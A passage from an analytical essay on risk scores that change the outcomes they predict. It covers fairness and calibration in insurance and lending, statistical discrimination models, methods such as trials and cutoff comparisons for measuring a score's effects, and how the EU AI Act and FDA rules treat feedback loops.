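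This counts only what each man gains from the policy. Charles still pays $1,500 a year more than David because of a disease he didn't choose. Pantin accepts that society may owe Charles help but thinks it should come from somewhere other than insurance prices, which leaves Charles paying the full difference where no such help exists.

*Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2023) relates this old dispute to the newer one about scores. If an insurer charges everyone in a class that class's average loss, its premiums are calibrated within each class. The rival principle is solidarity, under which people contribute equally to the pool whatever their risk. The paper links solidarity to independence, which requires scores to have the same distribution in each group.

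Suppose 100 men cost a car insurer an average of $600 each and 100 women cost it an average of $400 each. Premiums of $600 for men and $400 for women are calibrated within each sex. A premium of $500 for everyone is independent of sex and still covers the claims, but it is $100 above the women's average cost and $100 below the men's. No set of premiums can be both calibrated within each sex and independent of sex unless men and women cost the same on average.

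However, the $500 premium is also calibrated if the insurer treats all 200 drivers as one class. So calibration can't settle how much people should share their risks, because someone has to choose the classes before calibration can be checked.

### "No one has a true expected loss"

The legal scholar Kenneth Abraham, who wrote *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification*, says that "No one has a true expected loss." Fröhlich and Williamson use this line to answer an insurer who might reply that the right class is the one that reveals a person's own risk.

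De Jong and Ferris describe a group of Australian motorcyclists who complained to a regulator that sensible riders were paying for a few maniacs. A 50-year-old rider who has never made a claim has a high expected loss if the insurer averages over all motorcyclists, and a lower one if it averages over 50-year-olds with clean records. The insurer could also average over 50-year-old motorcyclists with clean records, or take into account his mileage and where he lives, and get a different figure each time. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

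Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses the same problem to argue against Hedden's claim that a calibrated score is equally good evidence for everyone. Suppose a lender gives 400 people a score of 20%, and the following numbers default.

| | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 100 men and 100 men | 30 | 10 |
| 100 women and 100 women | 10 | 30 |

The score is calibrated for men, women, younger people and older people, because 20% of each group default, as the score predicts. But 30% of the younger men default. Hu points out that no imperfect score can be calibrated within every group, because an analyst could always define a group made up of the people it got wrong. Calibration by race therefore doesn't guarantee that a Black borrower and a white borrower with the same score are equally risky, once the lender considers what else it knows about them.

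Abraham's claim undermines the idea that a premium simply measures what a person costs, though some classes are still better than others. A premium based on mileage, for example, will usually predict insurance claims better than one that ignores it. Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024), in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, go further and call the risks used in insurance social conventions, since regulators decide which evidence insurers may use and how far their estimates can differ. Even estimates for whole populations vary a lot. Life expectancies for Japanese women in 2070 differ by 11 years between mortality tables.

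Performativity gives another reason to doubt that a person has one true expected loss. The American drivers who agreed to monitoring made 23% fewer claims while the device was in the car. Even an insurer that knew everything about a driver couldn't work out her expected loss until it had decided how to charge her.

### Who should bear the cost

A person can pay for a risk without being responsible for it. Insurers charge 18-year-old drivers more because drivers of that age have more accidents, and a careful 18-year-old pays the higher premium too. Fröhlich and Williamson call this "responsibilization", meaning that an institution holds someone responsible whether or not she is.

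Insurers can have good reasons for charging higher-risk customers more that don't involve blame. They may want to stop low-risk customers from leaving, or to give people a reason to be careful. The second reason relies on performativity, because the premium is supposed to reduce the risk it measures. That reason applies only to risks people can change, such as driving too fast, and not to genetic risks.

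Many people think insurers should charge for risks within a person's control and ignore the rest. De Jong and Ferris cite a survey in which 67% thought it fair to charge smokers more, but only 14% said the same about people with a predisposition to cancer.

But what counts as control has changed over time. By the 1960s it was known that smokers lived much shorter lives, yet most life insurers didn't charge them more until the 1980s. Fröhlich and Williamson attribute the delay to how socially acceptable smoking was. There was also a scientific dispute about whether smoking caused cancer. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that the same genes might incline people to smoke and give them cancer (Barry and Charpentier, 2022, *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*). If he had been right, smokers would have been unlucky, and charging them more would have been like charging for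 a predisposition.

Health insurers had been indifferent to smoking but were much quicker to act on HIV, and many refused to cover people who had it. The philosopher Norman Daniels, who drew this contrast, suspected in 1990 that homophobia and dislike of drug users had made people readier to treat the infection as the result of a chosen lifestyle.

Whether people control a risk is partly a factual question, since they can change how they drive but not their genes. But people can reduce many other risks only with difficulty or sacrifice. Giving up cigarettes is harder for someone prone to addiction, and moving away from an earthquake zone may take most of a family's savings. Heras and colleagues report that although night driving predicts claims well, only 30% of Americans accept it as a reason for higher premiums, because charging more for it would penalise people who work night shifts. Those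 workers could find other jobs, so saying that they control the risk is partly a judgement that it's fair to expect them to do so.

Pricing can also make a risk worse. In the 1980s, British life insurers asked applicants whether they had ever taken an HIV test. Anyone who had, even with a negative result, had to answer more questions about how they lived. De Jong and Ferris report that some doctors began warning patients against the test. People who avoid a test can't get treatment for what it would have found, so the insurers' question could have increased the risk it was meant to measure. In 1994, the insurers' trade association recommended dropping questions about negative tests.

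American car insurers have faced a similar argument about credit scores, which predict insurance losses well. A 2019 article by the sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied how policymakers debated their use. In Barry and Charpentier's account of the article, insurers said that good credit reflected careful behaviour. Public representatives replied that credit scores predicted whether a driver would file a claim after an accident, but not whether she would have one. This seems plausible, because a driver with savings can pay for a dent herself and keep her discount. Policymakers were reluctant to accept that people might "deserve to pay more" because they earned little.

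That objection doesn't require the premium to change anyone's risk. A performative version would add that a higher car premium makes it harder for a driver to pay her debts, which lowers her credit score again. The Mexican credit card results suggest that this effect is usually small.

### Two groups that start out the same

With credit-based premiums, the difference in claims exists before the insurer sets a price. *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1992), by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, models a case in which an institution's expectations produce the difference. Employers in the model can't observe workers' skills directly, so employers' beliefs and workers' productivity determine each other.

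An invented example shows how this can happen. Two groups have 100 workers each. In each group, 40 workers could train for skilled work for $3,000, 40 for $6,000 and 20 for $9,000. A skilled job is worth an extra $10,000 to a worker. The employer sees only a test result. Trained workers pass 40% of the time, and untrained workers fail 80% of the time. All other results are unclear. The employer loses three times as much by appointing an untrained worker as it gains by appointing a trained one, so it wants at least a 75% chance that the person has trained.

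The employer expects most people in group A to have trained, so it hires those who pass or get an unclear result. A trained worker is sure of a job and an untrained one has a 20% chance, which makes training worth $8,000, and 80 people train. The employer expects fewer people in group B to have trained, so it hires only those who pass. Training raises a worker's chance of a job from zero to 40%, which is worth $4,000, so only 40 people train.

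| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who train | 80 | 40 |
| People with an unclear result | 52 | 36 |
| Trained people among them | 48 (92%) | 24 (67%) |
| People who get skilled jobs | 84 | 16 |

The employer's expectations about both groups are correct. A score based on the test and the worker's group would be 92% for someone in group A with an unclear result and 67% for someone in group B with the same result. The score is calibrated within each group, and the employer applies the same 75% cutoff to everyone. But the groups began with identical opportunities, and the employer's expectations created the whole difference between them.

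Now suppose the analyst leaves the worker's group out of the score. Of the 88 people with unclear results, 72 have trained, so they all score 82%. This is too low for group A and too high for group B, so the score is no longer calibrated within groups. But 82% is above the cutoff, so the employer starts appointing people with unclear results from both groups. Training becomes worth $8,000 to everyone, and 80 people in each group train. The next score is 92% for both groups and is calibrated within each.

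When a score can't both be calibrated within groups and ignore group membership, Hedden is inclined to let it use group membership. In this example, that choice would preserve the gap indefinitely. The example fits better with the view in Loi and Heitz's *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) that breaking calibration within groups is unfair in some cases but not in others.

Ignoring which group an applicant belongs to doesn't always help. If group B had 400 people, the combined score for an unclear result would be 73%, just below the cutoff, so the employer would turn down everyone with an unclear result. Group A would then fall to group B's level.

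Coate and Loury's own theorem is that affirmative action can also leave employers correctly believing that two equally endowed groups are unequally productive. Suppose the government orders the employer to give 84 skilled jobs to each group. If only 40 people in group B have trained, the employer has to appoint 32 who failed the test. An untrained worker in group B then has a 73% chance of a skilled job, so training is worth less than $2,700 and nobody in the group trains. If 80 people in group B had already trained, the employer could have met the order without appointing anyone who failed.

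This outcome is possible but not inevitable. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) created this kind of discrimination among experimental subjects and then paid firms to hire the workers they had been avoiding. Subsidies of different sizes and lengths practically eliminated discrimination while they were in force. The bad outcome also depends on how employers hire. A trained worker in group B could offer a bond that she would lose if she proved unqualified, and the gap could close if employers accepted such bonds.

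Redlining may be a real example of the same process. Barry and Charpentier cite a 1960s US government survey that found that many financial institutions refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods, and that services and infrastructure in some cities had deteriorated as a result. A lender that assessed those neighbourhoods afterwards might have been correct to call them riskier.

### When a fairness rule changes the borrowers

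Rules meant to make lending fairer can also change people's prospects. In 2018, Lydia Liu and colleagues analysed lenders that must follow a fairness rule, such as approving the same share of applicants from each group. They found that the rule can leave the group it is meant to protect worse off than it would be without the rule, because borrowers who default end up with lower credit scores.

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then improves her expected score only if she has more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. The lender makes a profit only if that chance is above 80%. A disadvantaged group has 300 applicants, of whom 100 have a 90% chance of repaying, 100 have a 75% chance and 100 a 50% chance.

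| Rule | Applicants approved | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | The 100 safest | +17.5 points |
| Match a group in which two-thirds get loans | The 200 safest | +23.75 points |
| Match a group in which everyone gets a loan | All 300 | +11.25 points |

The first rule helps because the lender had been refusing people who would have gained from a loan. Under the second, the lender makes loans to 100 people who lose an average of 37.5 points each. Musto's former bankrupts, who borrowed more and fell further behind once their records disappeared, may have been in a similar position.

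A score can also pass a fairness test before deployment and fail it afterwards, even if the people stay the same. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) simulates loan applicants from two groups, one with more low-income people. A low-income applicant has a 30% chance of becoming a homeowner without a loan and an 81% chance with one. At first, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants in both groups, so 45% of them become homeowners. A forecast of 45% based only on income is then calibrated within each group.

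Once loan officers have the forecast, they start approving more low-income applicants from the poorer group. If they approve 90% of them, 76% become homeowners. The forecast is still right for low-income applicants in the other group, but it is 31 percentage points too low for those in the poorer group. By this measure the forecast has become unfair, although the only change is that more people in the disadvantaged group own homes. Mishler and Dalmasso note that the more a forecast influences decisions, the larger such gaps can become.

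They propose testing fairness against what would happen under one fixed decision. Without a loan, low-income applicants in both groups have a 30% chance of owning a home, however many loans the lender makes. This solves the problem in their simulation, where only the lenders' decisions change. It wouldn't solve the problem Coate and Loury describe, because people in group B have fewer skills by the time they apply. A forecast of how each applicant would perform if appointed would still favour group A.

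### Objections that would stand anyway

Some objections to calibrated scores would be just as strong if scores never changed anything. Charles would still pay for a disease he didn't choose, and the reference class problem would arise even for a score that nobody used.

The same is true when an older injustice produced the difference. In 1884 Massachusetts banned life insurers from charging Black customers different rates. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, supported by the insurer Prudential, published a book documenting the higher death rate of Black Americans. He blamed the difference on race itself and argued that insuring Black and white people at the same rates would be inequitable. Barry and Charpentier note that others would have looked for environmental and social causes. Even if his death rates were accurate, premiums based on them would have charged people for the effects of poverty and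 discrimination, including any that insurance had no part in causing.

The objections that do depend on performativity are to the defence that an insurer or lender only passes on a cost that already exists. If its price creates part of the cost, it needs another justification for charging people for that part. In ordinary consumer lending that part seems to be small, so anyone who thinks borrowers with poor scores pay too much has to argue mainly from need or past injustice.

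In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, the employer's expectations cause the entire gap. Nobody knows how much of any real difference in skills arises this way, and a score calibrated within each group would be the same whether expectations caused all of the difference or none of it.

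## How should a score that changes outcomes be built, tested and governed?

Calibration can't show how much of a person's risk existed before anyone used the score. Those who build and use scores need other evidence for that, and the kind they need depends on what they want the score to estimate.

### Three estimates for one patient

Most risk scores estimate what will happen to a person if institutions keep treating similar people as they have in the past. For example, a hospital discharging a hypothetical 78-year-old woman can leave her alone, phone her during the first week or send a nurse to her home. In the past, doctors sent a nurse to almost everyone like her, and 12% were readmitted within a month. With phone calls instead, 15% would have been readmitted, and with no follow-up, 40%. Calls cost $50, visits cost $600, and the hospital values avoiding a readmission at $10,000.

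| Estimate | Result for this patient | Decision it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under past practice | 12% | No follow-up, if the hospital's cutoff is 20% |
| Risk under each action | 40% with nothing, 15% with calls, 12% with visits | Send a nurse |
| Benefit of acting, minus its cost | $2,450 for calls, $2,200 for visits | Phone her |

The 12% is accurate, but it is low because nurses follow up with her, just as the pneumonia patients with asthma appeared low-risk because of the care they received. If a hospital used the score to withhold follow-up, her risk would more than triple. Visits lower her risk by three percentage points more than calls do, but that reduction is worth $300 and the visits cost $550 more.

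The risks in the middle row are predictions under intervention. In symbols, each one is

r(a) = E[Y | X = x, do(A = a)]

Y is 1 if the patient returns and 0 if she doesn't, x is what the hospital knows about her, and do(A = a) means that the hospital takes action a whatever the doctors would otherwise have chosen. If doctors have no other information about who will return, the risk under past practice is the average of the risks r(a), weighted by how often doctors took each action. When the hospital replaces visits with calls, that average rises from 12% to 15%, but each r(a) stays the same.

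The most useful number here is also the hardest to get. The hospital's records contain hardly any patients like her who had no follow-up, and those few may have gone without it because they had relatives to look after them. In that case the records would understate the 40%. The hospital would need an experiment, or a good argument that the patients who went without follow-up were otherwise similar to those who had it.

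### Forecasts that depend on an action

A set of predictions under intervention can also solve the problem of the hospital that had no correct score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies conditional forecasts, which give a separate prediction for each value of another variable, such as an action. Climate scientists make such forecasts when they predict temperatures under different levels of pollution.

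Their main example is a simplified epidemic. Officials order social distancing if a forecaster puts the chance of many Covid infections above 50%. Distancing always works, and infections always spread without it. As at the hospital, no single forecast can be right. But the forecaster can predict many infections without distancing and few with it. Officials then order distancing, infections stay low, and the forecast is correct.

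This works because the forecast affects infections only through the officials' order. If a forecast of many infections also frightened people into staying at home, there might be few infections even without an order. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know what influences what, but not how strongly, the stated action must block every route from the forecast to the outcome for us to be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists.

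Courts would often break this condition. Suppose a tool gives a defendant a 40% chance of returning to court if she gets probation. Her probation officer sees the high score, checks on her weekly instead of monthly and catches more breaches of the rules. Her chance of returning is now above 40%, even though the judge chose the action in the forecast. The developer could give separate forecasts for probation with weekly and monthly checks, but each extra option leaves fewer past cases to base each forecast on.

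The condition also fails if something the forecaster can't see affects both the action and the outcome. If doctors respond to the forecasts by reserving nurse visits for patients who look frail, more than 12% of the visited patients will return, even though the visits work as well as before.

A forecast of what an action would lead to can't be checked if nobody takes that action. In the epidemic example, officials always order distancing, so they never find out whether infections would have spread without it. A forecaster who wanted them to order it could exaggerate the danger without being caught, much like the forecaster in Hudson's example who understated the benefits of the better treatment. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules don't generally reward correct forecasts when the forecast affects which action is taken. One of their remedies is to pay the forecaster partly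 for accuracy and partly for how well the decision turns out.

### Giving the score to some sites and not others

The most reliable way to measure a score's effect is to choose at random which hospitals, schools or courts get it, then compare outcomes at those that got it with outcomes at those that didn't. The difference reflects how people respond to the score, including when they ignore it.

Randomising individual patients within one hospital is cheaper but can mislead. Doctors who see scores for half their patients may start to treat the other half differently, which hides the effect. If nurses have time for only 50 calls, patients with scores may get calls that would otherwise have gone to patients without scores. The score would then appear to help even if the total number of readmissions hadn't changed.

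The disadvantage of randomising sites is that patients at the same hospital have a lot in common, so each extra patient adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per site and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between sites. With 20 hospitals, 500 patients at each and a ρ of just 0.02, the divisor is about 11, so 10,000 patients provide as much information as about 900 unrelated ones. If the usual readmission rate is 20%, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. A trial of that size could easily miss a fall from 20% to 16%.

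People may also object to withholding a promising score from half the sites. If an institution can't introduce the score everywhere at once anyway, it can randomize the order and compare sites that have the score with those still waiting.

### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Researchers in Wisconsin and Virginia measured the effects of scores without an experiment by comparing people just above a cutoff with people just below it. This method costs little and deprives no one of anything, because the institution has already set the cutoff for its own reasons.

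Comparing people on either side of a cutoff requires many people close to it, and even Wisconsin had too few to show whether its labels helped. People also must not have chosen their side. Borrowers who pay to move from 59 points to 60 may differ from those who stay at 59, in which case a difference in their outcomes is weak evidence of the loan's effect. The result also applies only near the cutoff and doesn't capture how people respond to the exact scores.

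### Learning from old scores

An institution that has kept its old scores may be able to use them to estimate what would happen if the same person had a different score. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang try to do this by fitting a second model that predicts each person's outcome from her features and the score she was given.

The difficulty is that most formulas always give the same score to people with the same features. Suppose a lender scores borrowers only on missed payments. The score is 10% for none and rises by eight points for each one, and the default rates match it exactly. Write m for the number of missed payments and s for the score in per cent. Two explanations fit the records:

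Default rate = 10 + 8m

Default rate = 5 + 4m + 0.5s

In the first formula the score has no effect, and in the second each point adds half a point to the default rate. Because s is always 10 + 8m, the two formulas give the same default rate for every borrower on record and differ only for scores the lender has never given. If the lender cut the score of a borrower with two missed payments from 26% to 16%, her risk would stay at 26% under the first formula and fall to 21% under the second. A million more records from the same lender wouldn't show which is right. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors prove that when a fixed formula produced the scores, records can't reveal the scores' effect without some further assumption about the formula or the effect.

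The paper describes three situations in which a score's effect on the outcome can be found. The simplest is when the scores contain some randomness, so that similar borrowers get different ones. For example, an institution might add random noise to protect people's privacy. The lender can then predict the effect of any new formula, as long as the old one could, by chance, have given each person the score that the new one gives. If the score affects the outcome only through the decision that follows, randomising the decision is enough. According to the paper, regulation prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random, although lenders in South Africa and Mexico have done so.

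A lender can also estimate a score's effect on the outcome when the score's formula is more complicated than the real relationship between the features and the outcome. Suppose each missed payment really adds the same amount to a borrower's risk, but the lender's score rises along a curve. A curve of the same shape in the default rates must then come from the score, and the lender can use its size to measure the effect. This costs nothing, but the lender has to know that the real relationship is a straight line. If it isn't, the lender will attribute defaults to the score that would have happened anyway.

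Analysts can also find the effect when scores come in a few categories, such as "low risk" and "high risk". Risk should change gradually with a borrower's features but jump where the category changes. This is the cutoff method again, and it gives the effect on people far from the cutoff only if the label adds the same amount to everyone's risk.

Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors tested these ideas on American census data with simulated effects added, so the tests show that the method can work but not that real scores meet its conditions. They also assume that scores change people's outcomes but not their features, which rules out borrowers who respond by improving their credit files. They advise changing a formula in small steps. If each point of the score adds half a percentage point to the default rate, the predictions of a model that ignores this effect will be off by about five percentage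 points after scores move by ten points.

### What to record besides accuracy

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that systems for intensive care and policing are meant to make their own predictions wrong. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether they work.

The hospital phoned 100 patients with a readmission score of 30%, and only 18 returned, 12 fewer than predicted. It can't credit the calls for that difference without a record of whom the nurses reached. If they reached only 10 patients, something else must have contributed, since those calls could have prevented at most 10 of the 12 readmissions.

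Next, the hospital should look at outcomes by group, because the average can improve even if some patients don't benefit. An average of 18% could mean that the risk fell to 6% for 50 patients who speak English and stayed at 30% for 50 who don't, because the nurses made every call in English.

The patients may also have changed. If another hospital has started taking the frailest patients, readmissions will fall with or without calls. For the same reason, banks and insurers should keep records of the people they turn away and the customers who leave.

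The original score and the records from before anyone used it are also worth keeping, because the cancer centre would need them to discover its mistake.

These records make a cause more or less plausible but rarely prove it. Fybish and Susnjak point out that methods for monitoring subgroups depend on strong assumptions about causes, and that a hold-out group gives cleaner evidence but raises ethical problems.

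### Explaining a score in its setting

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's standard of explainability-in-context requires more than the formula, which is what critics of COMPAS usually want to see. People must also be able to find out what data the developers used, how the scores influence judges and how the resulting sentences affect reoffending.

They contrast two kinds of predictor, both of which would pass an ordinary accuracy check. In their example, judges imprisoned more men, and being male predicts reoffending only because of those sentences. Membership of a white supremacist terrorist group also predicts reoffending, but they assume that members would reoffend whatever their sentence.

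A tool that met the standard would give the judge at least two forecasts. For Tyler, the 18-year-old who joined a gang in prison, it might estimate a 60% chance of reoffending after prison and 25% after probation. For the group member, it might estimate 60% after either sentence. A single score of 60% would make the two defendants look the same.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen place duties on developers and users. Developers should provide forecasts for different types and lengths of sentence, and should be accountable for harm that results if they don't. Courts should ask for an audit of a tool's performative effects before adopting it, and judges should consider how each sentence might change the defendant's prospects. Defendants and their lawyers should be able to question the forecasts and challenge a sentence if the score may have been self-fulfilling.

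One objection is that scores can also do good by changing outcomes, for example when a low score keeps someone out of a prison that would have made her more dangerous. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that their standard is mainly a way to find out what a score does, and that people can then decide which effects they want. Another objection is that the standard would cost so much that useful tools would never reach the courts. They answer that they aren't asking for a ban on the tools in the meantime. Judges' hunches can be self-fulfilling too, and their effects are probably harder to trace than those of a formula.

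The second reply is persuasive, but if courts have always imprisoned people like Tyler, the developer has no records of how such people behave on probation, and the 25% forecast is partly guesswork. The gap between 60% and 25% is also an estimate of the effect of prison, not of the score. If judges ignore the tool, the score changes nothing, so an audit would also have to study how judges respond to it.

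### Predicting crime or finding its causes

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen would improve the forecasts, but Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interventions over Predictions* that researchers should stop using machine learning to forecast individual crime. They want researchers to use it instead to identify possible causes of crime, and then to test those causes, preferably in randomised trials.

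They argue that a good predictor can be useless as a guide to action. For example, intensive policing may cause both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts arrest, so a court might send resentful people to therapy. Even if the therapy changed their attitudes, the police would arrest them just as often.

A real cause can also be a poor predictor. Poverty may be a large part of why people come before a court, but if nearly all of them are poor, knowing that someone is poor doesn't help predict whether they will be arrested again, so a developer looking for accuracy will leave it out.

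Barabas and colleagues are right that a forecast of reoffending doesn't tell a judge what would prevent it. But finding causes doesn't remove the need for forecasts. Suppose trials show that a training programme prevents a quarter of reoffending. It would prevent 10 offences among 100 people with a 40% risk and only 2.5 among 100 people with a 10% risk, so a court with few places on the programme still needs to know who is at high risk without it. Judges also have to sentence people before such trials are finished.

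Good trials are also scarce. According to a survey that Barabas and colleagues cite, only 16% of evaluations of criminal justice measures in the United States used randomised experiments. Prisons and courts have few resources for them, and some people object to assigning vulnerable defendants to a comparison group. Still, researchers have run such experiments in some places, including Philadelphia, where a trial compared lighter and heavier supervision of low-risk offenders.

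### Deciding how much scrutiny a score needs

Not every score needs a trial. Fybish and Susnjak propose rating each model as low, medium or high on two scales. Strength is how much using the model changes the data, and impact is how serious the consequences of that change are. A hurricane forecast can save many lives, but it is low on both scales because it doesn't affect the hurricane.

| Use | Strength | Impact |
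|---|---|---|
| Ordering stock for shops | Low | Medium |
| Recommending music | Medium | Low |
| Deciding on bail | Medium | High |
| Credit scoring | High | High |

For models like the one that orders stock, they think it is enough to watch for drift from outside causes. They accept automatic retraining for music, where a mistake does little harm. When the stakes are high, as with bail and credit, they want people to redesign and supervise the model instead of letting software refit it, no matter how strongly the model changes outcomes.

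Fybish and Susnjak admit that their ratings are subjective. They rate the strength of the effect in credit as high because the prediction "directly causes the outcome it seeks to predict", but the Mexican experiment suggests that it is closer to low. An institution would do better to measure the strength before rating it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also suggest routinely judging predictive systems on their performativity, alongside their accuracy and the computing power they need.

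### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence a system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must deal with any loops that remain.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, as passed in 2024, includes assessing people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. It doesn't include car insurance, so this part of the law doesn't apply to an insurer that prices car policies by how people brake.

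As of December 2026, the rule on feedback loops doesn't yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier delayed it. The National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, education and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The delay covers all the requirements for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Steptoe. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, and by October only one had appeared.

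Even when the rule applies, it may miss many of the effects that matter here. A bank that replaces one fixed formula with another every January could argue that its system doesn't continue to learn. A high interest rate can also cause a default even if the bank never refits its model, and then there is no later input to protect. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops as one reason new data may differ from the training data, along with changes such as a new X-ray machine. On that reading, the rule mainly protects the model's performance.

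The EU's AI Act requires developers to test and declare a high-risk system's accuracy, but it doesn't require a trial or any other measurement of how the system affects people's outcomes. Its closest requirement is that public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, assess possible harm to fundamental rights before they first use a system. A bank could do that on paper without finding out whether its interest rates cause defaults.

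The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), may make some monitoring easier. To compare outcomes by race or health, an institution needs sensitive data that privacy law restricts. The regulation lets more developers and users process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It mentions scoring tools for public permits and licences as systems that could exclude some groups.

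### What the FDA requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a device. Some software that only advises doctors doesn't count, if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to apply to the FDA again. But a December 2022 law lets the FDA approve future updates in advance through a "predetermined change control plan".

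In its guidance on these plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the updates it expects to make, explain how it will retrain and test each version, and assess the benefits and risks. The tests concern the model's performance, such as how closely its outputs match known diagnoses. In the guidance, the FDA doesn't generally ask for a trial to show that patients do better when doctors use the new version.

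If the cancer centre's model were a regulated device, its refitted score could pass a test of this kind even though the patients with fast-growing tumours would still get no radiotherapy.
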